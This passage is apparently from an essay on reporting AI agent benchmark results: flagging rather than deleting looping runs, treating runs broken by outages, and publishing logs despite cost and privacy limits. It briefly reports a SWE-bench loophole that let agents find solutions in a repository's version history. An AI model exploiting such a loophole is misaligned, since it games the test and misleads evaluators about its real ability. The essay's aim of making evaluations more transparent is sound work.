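Evaluators should fix the loop rule before they see the scores, but readers often can't tell whether they did. A rule chosen afterwards does less harm if the evaluator publishes flags instead of deleting runs. In the example, deleting the five looping runs gives 13 of 25, or 52.0%. A stricter rule might flag four more failed runs, and deleting all nine would give 13 of 21, or 61.9%. If the runs are kept, the score is 46.7% under both rules and only the number of flags changes.

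If a better rule turns up after the evaluation, the evaluator can report the counts under both.

#### Broken runs distort the score

I think it is wrong to count an agent's run as a failure when the API was down, which is why the rules above call for a rerun after an outage. In the audit by Masters and colleagues, 11 of the entries keep every broken run as a zero without comment. This can mislead readers as much as deleting the runs.

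Cases are difficult when the cause is unclear, such as a time-out that both the agent and the provider may have contributed to. If the logs don't show the cause and a rerun isn't possible, the evaluator can report the range of possible scores, as with cutoffs. A wide range is inconvenient but more accurate than a single score based on a guess.

#### Logs are expensive and can be private

Full logs may contain customer data, passwords or licensed text. They can also reveal the tasks of a private benchmark, and published solutions may end up in the training data of later models. Storing and cleaning the logs also takes work.

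Evaluators can still publish the counts, which reveal almost nothing about individual tasks. CAISI suggests sharing logs for a representative subset of tasks, which keeps the rest of the test set secret. If even that is impossible, evaluators can describe their configuration and how they reviewed the runs. A drops manifest can record which fields are missing and why, and whether the published files are complete, redacted or available only on request.

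Sharing logs has already helped find problems. The public logs of SWE-bench submissions let other people measure the effect of a loophole that had allowed agents to find solutions in a repository's version history. CAISI discovered from other evaluators' logs that it was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they were running it without.

Logs of failed runs can also be useful for other research. Masters and colleagues reanalysed public records from MAESTRO, which tests teams of agents. The median failed run used 78,523 tokens, and the median successful one used 11,586. This doesn't prove that the extra work caused the failures, since harder tasks probably need more of it. But nobody could have made the comparison if the public records had contained only scores or left out the failed runs.
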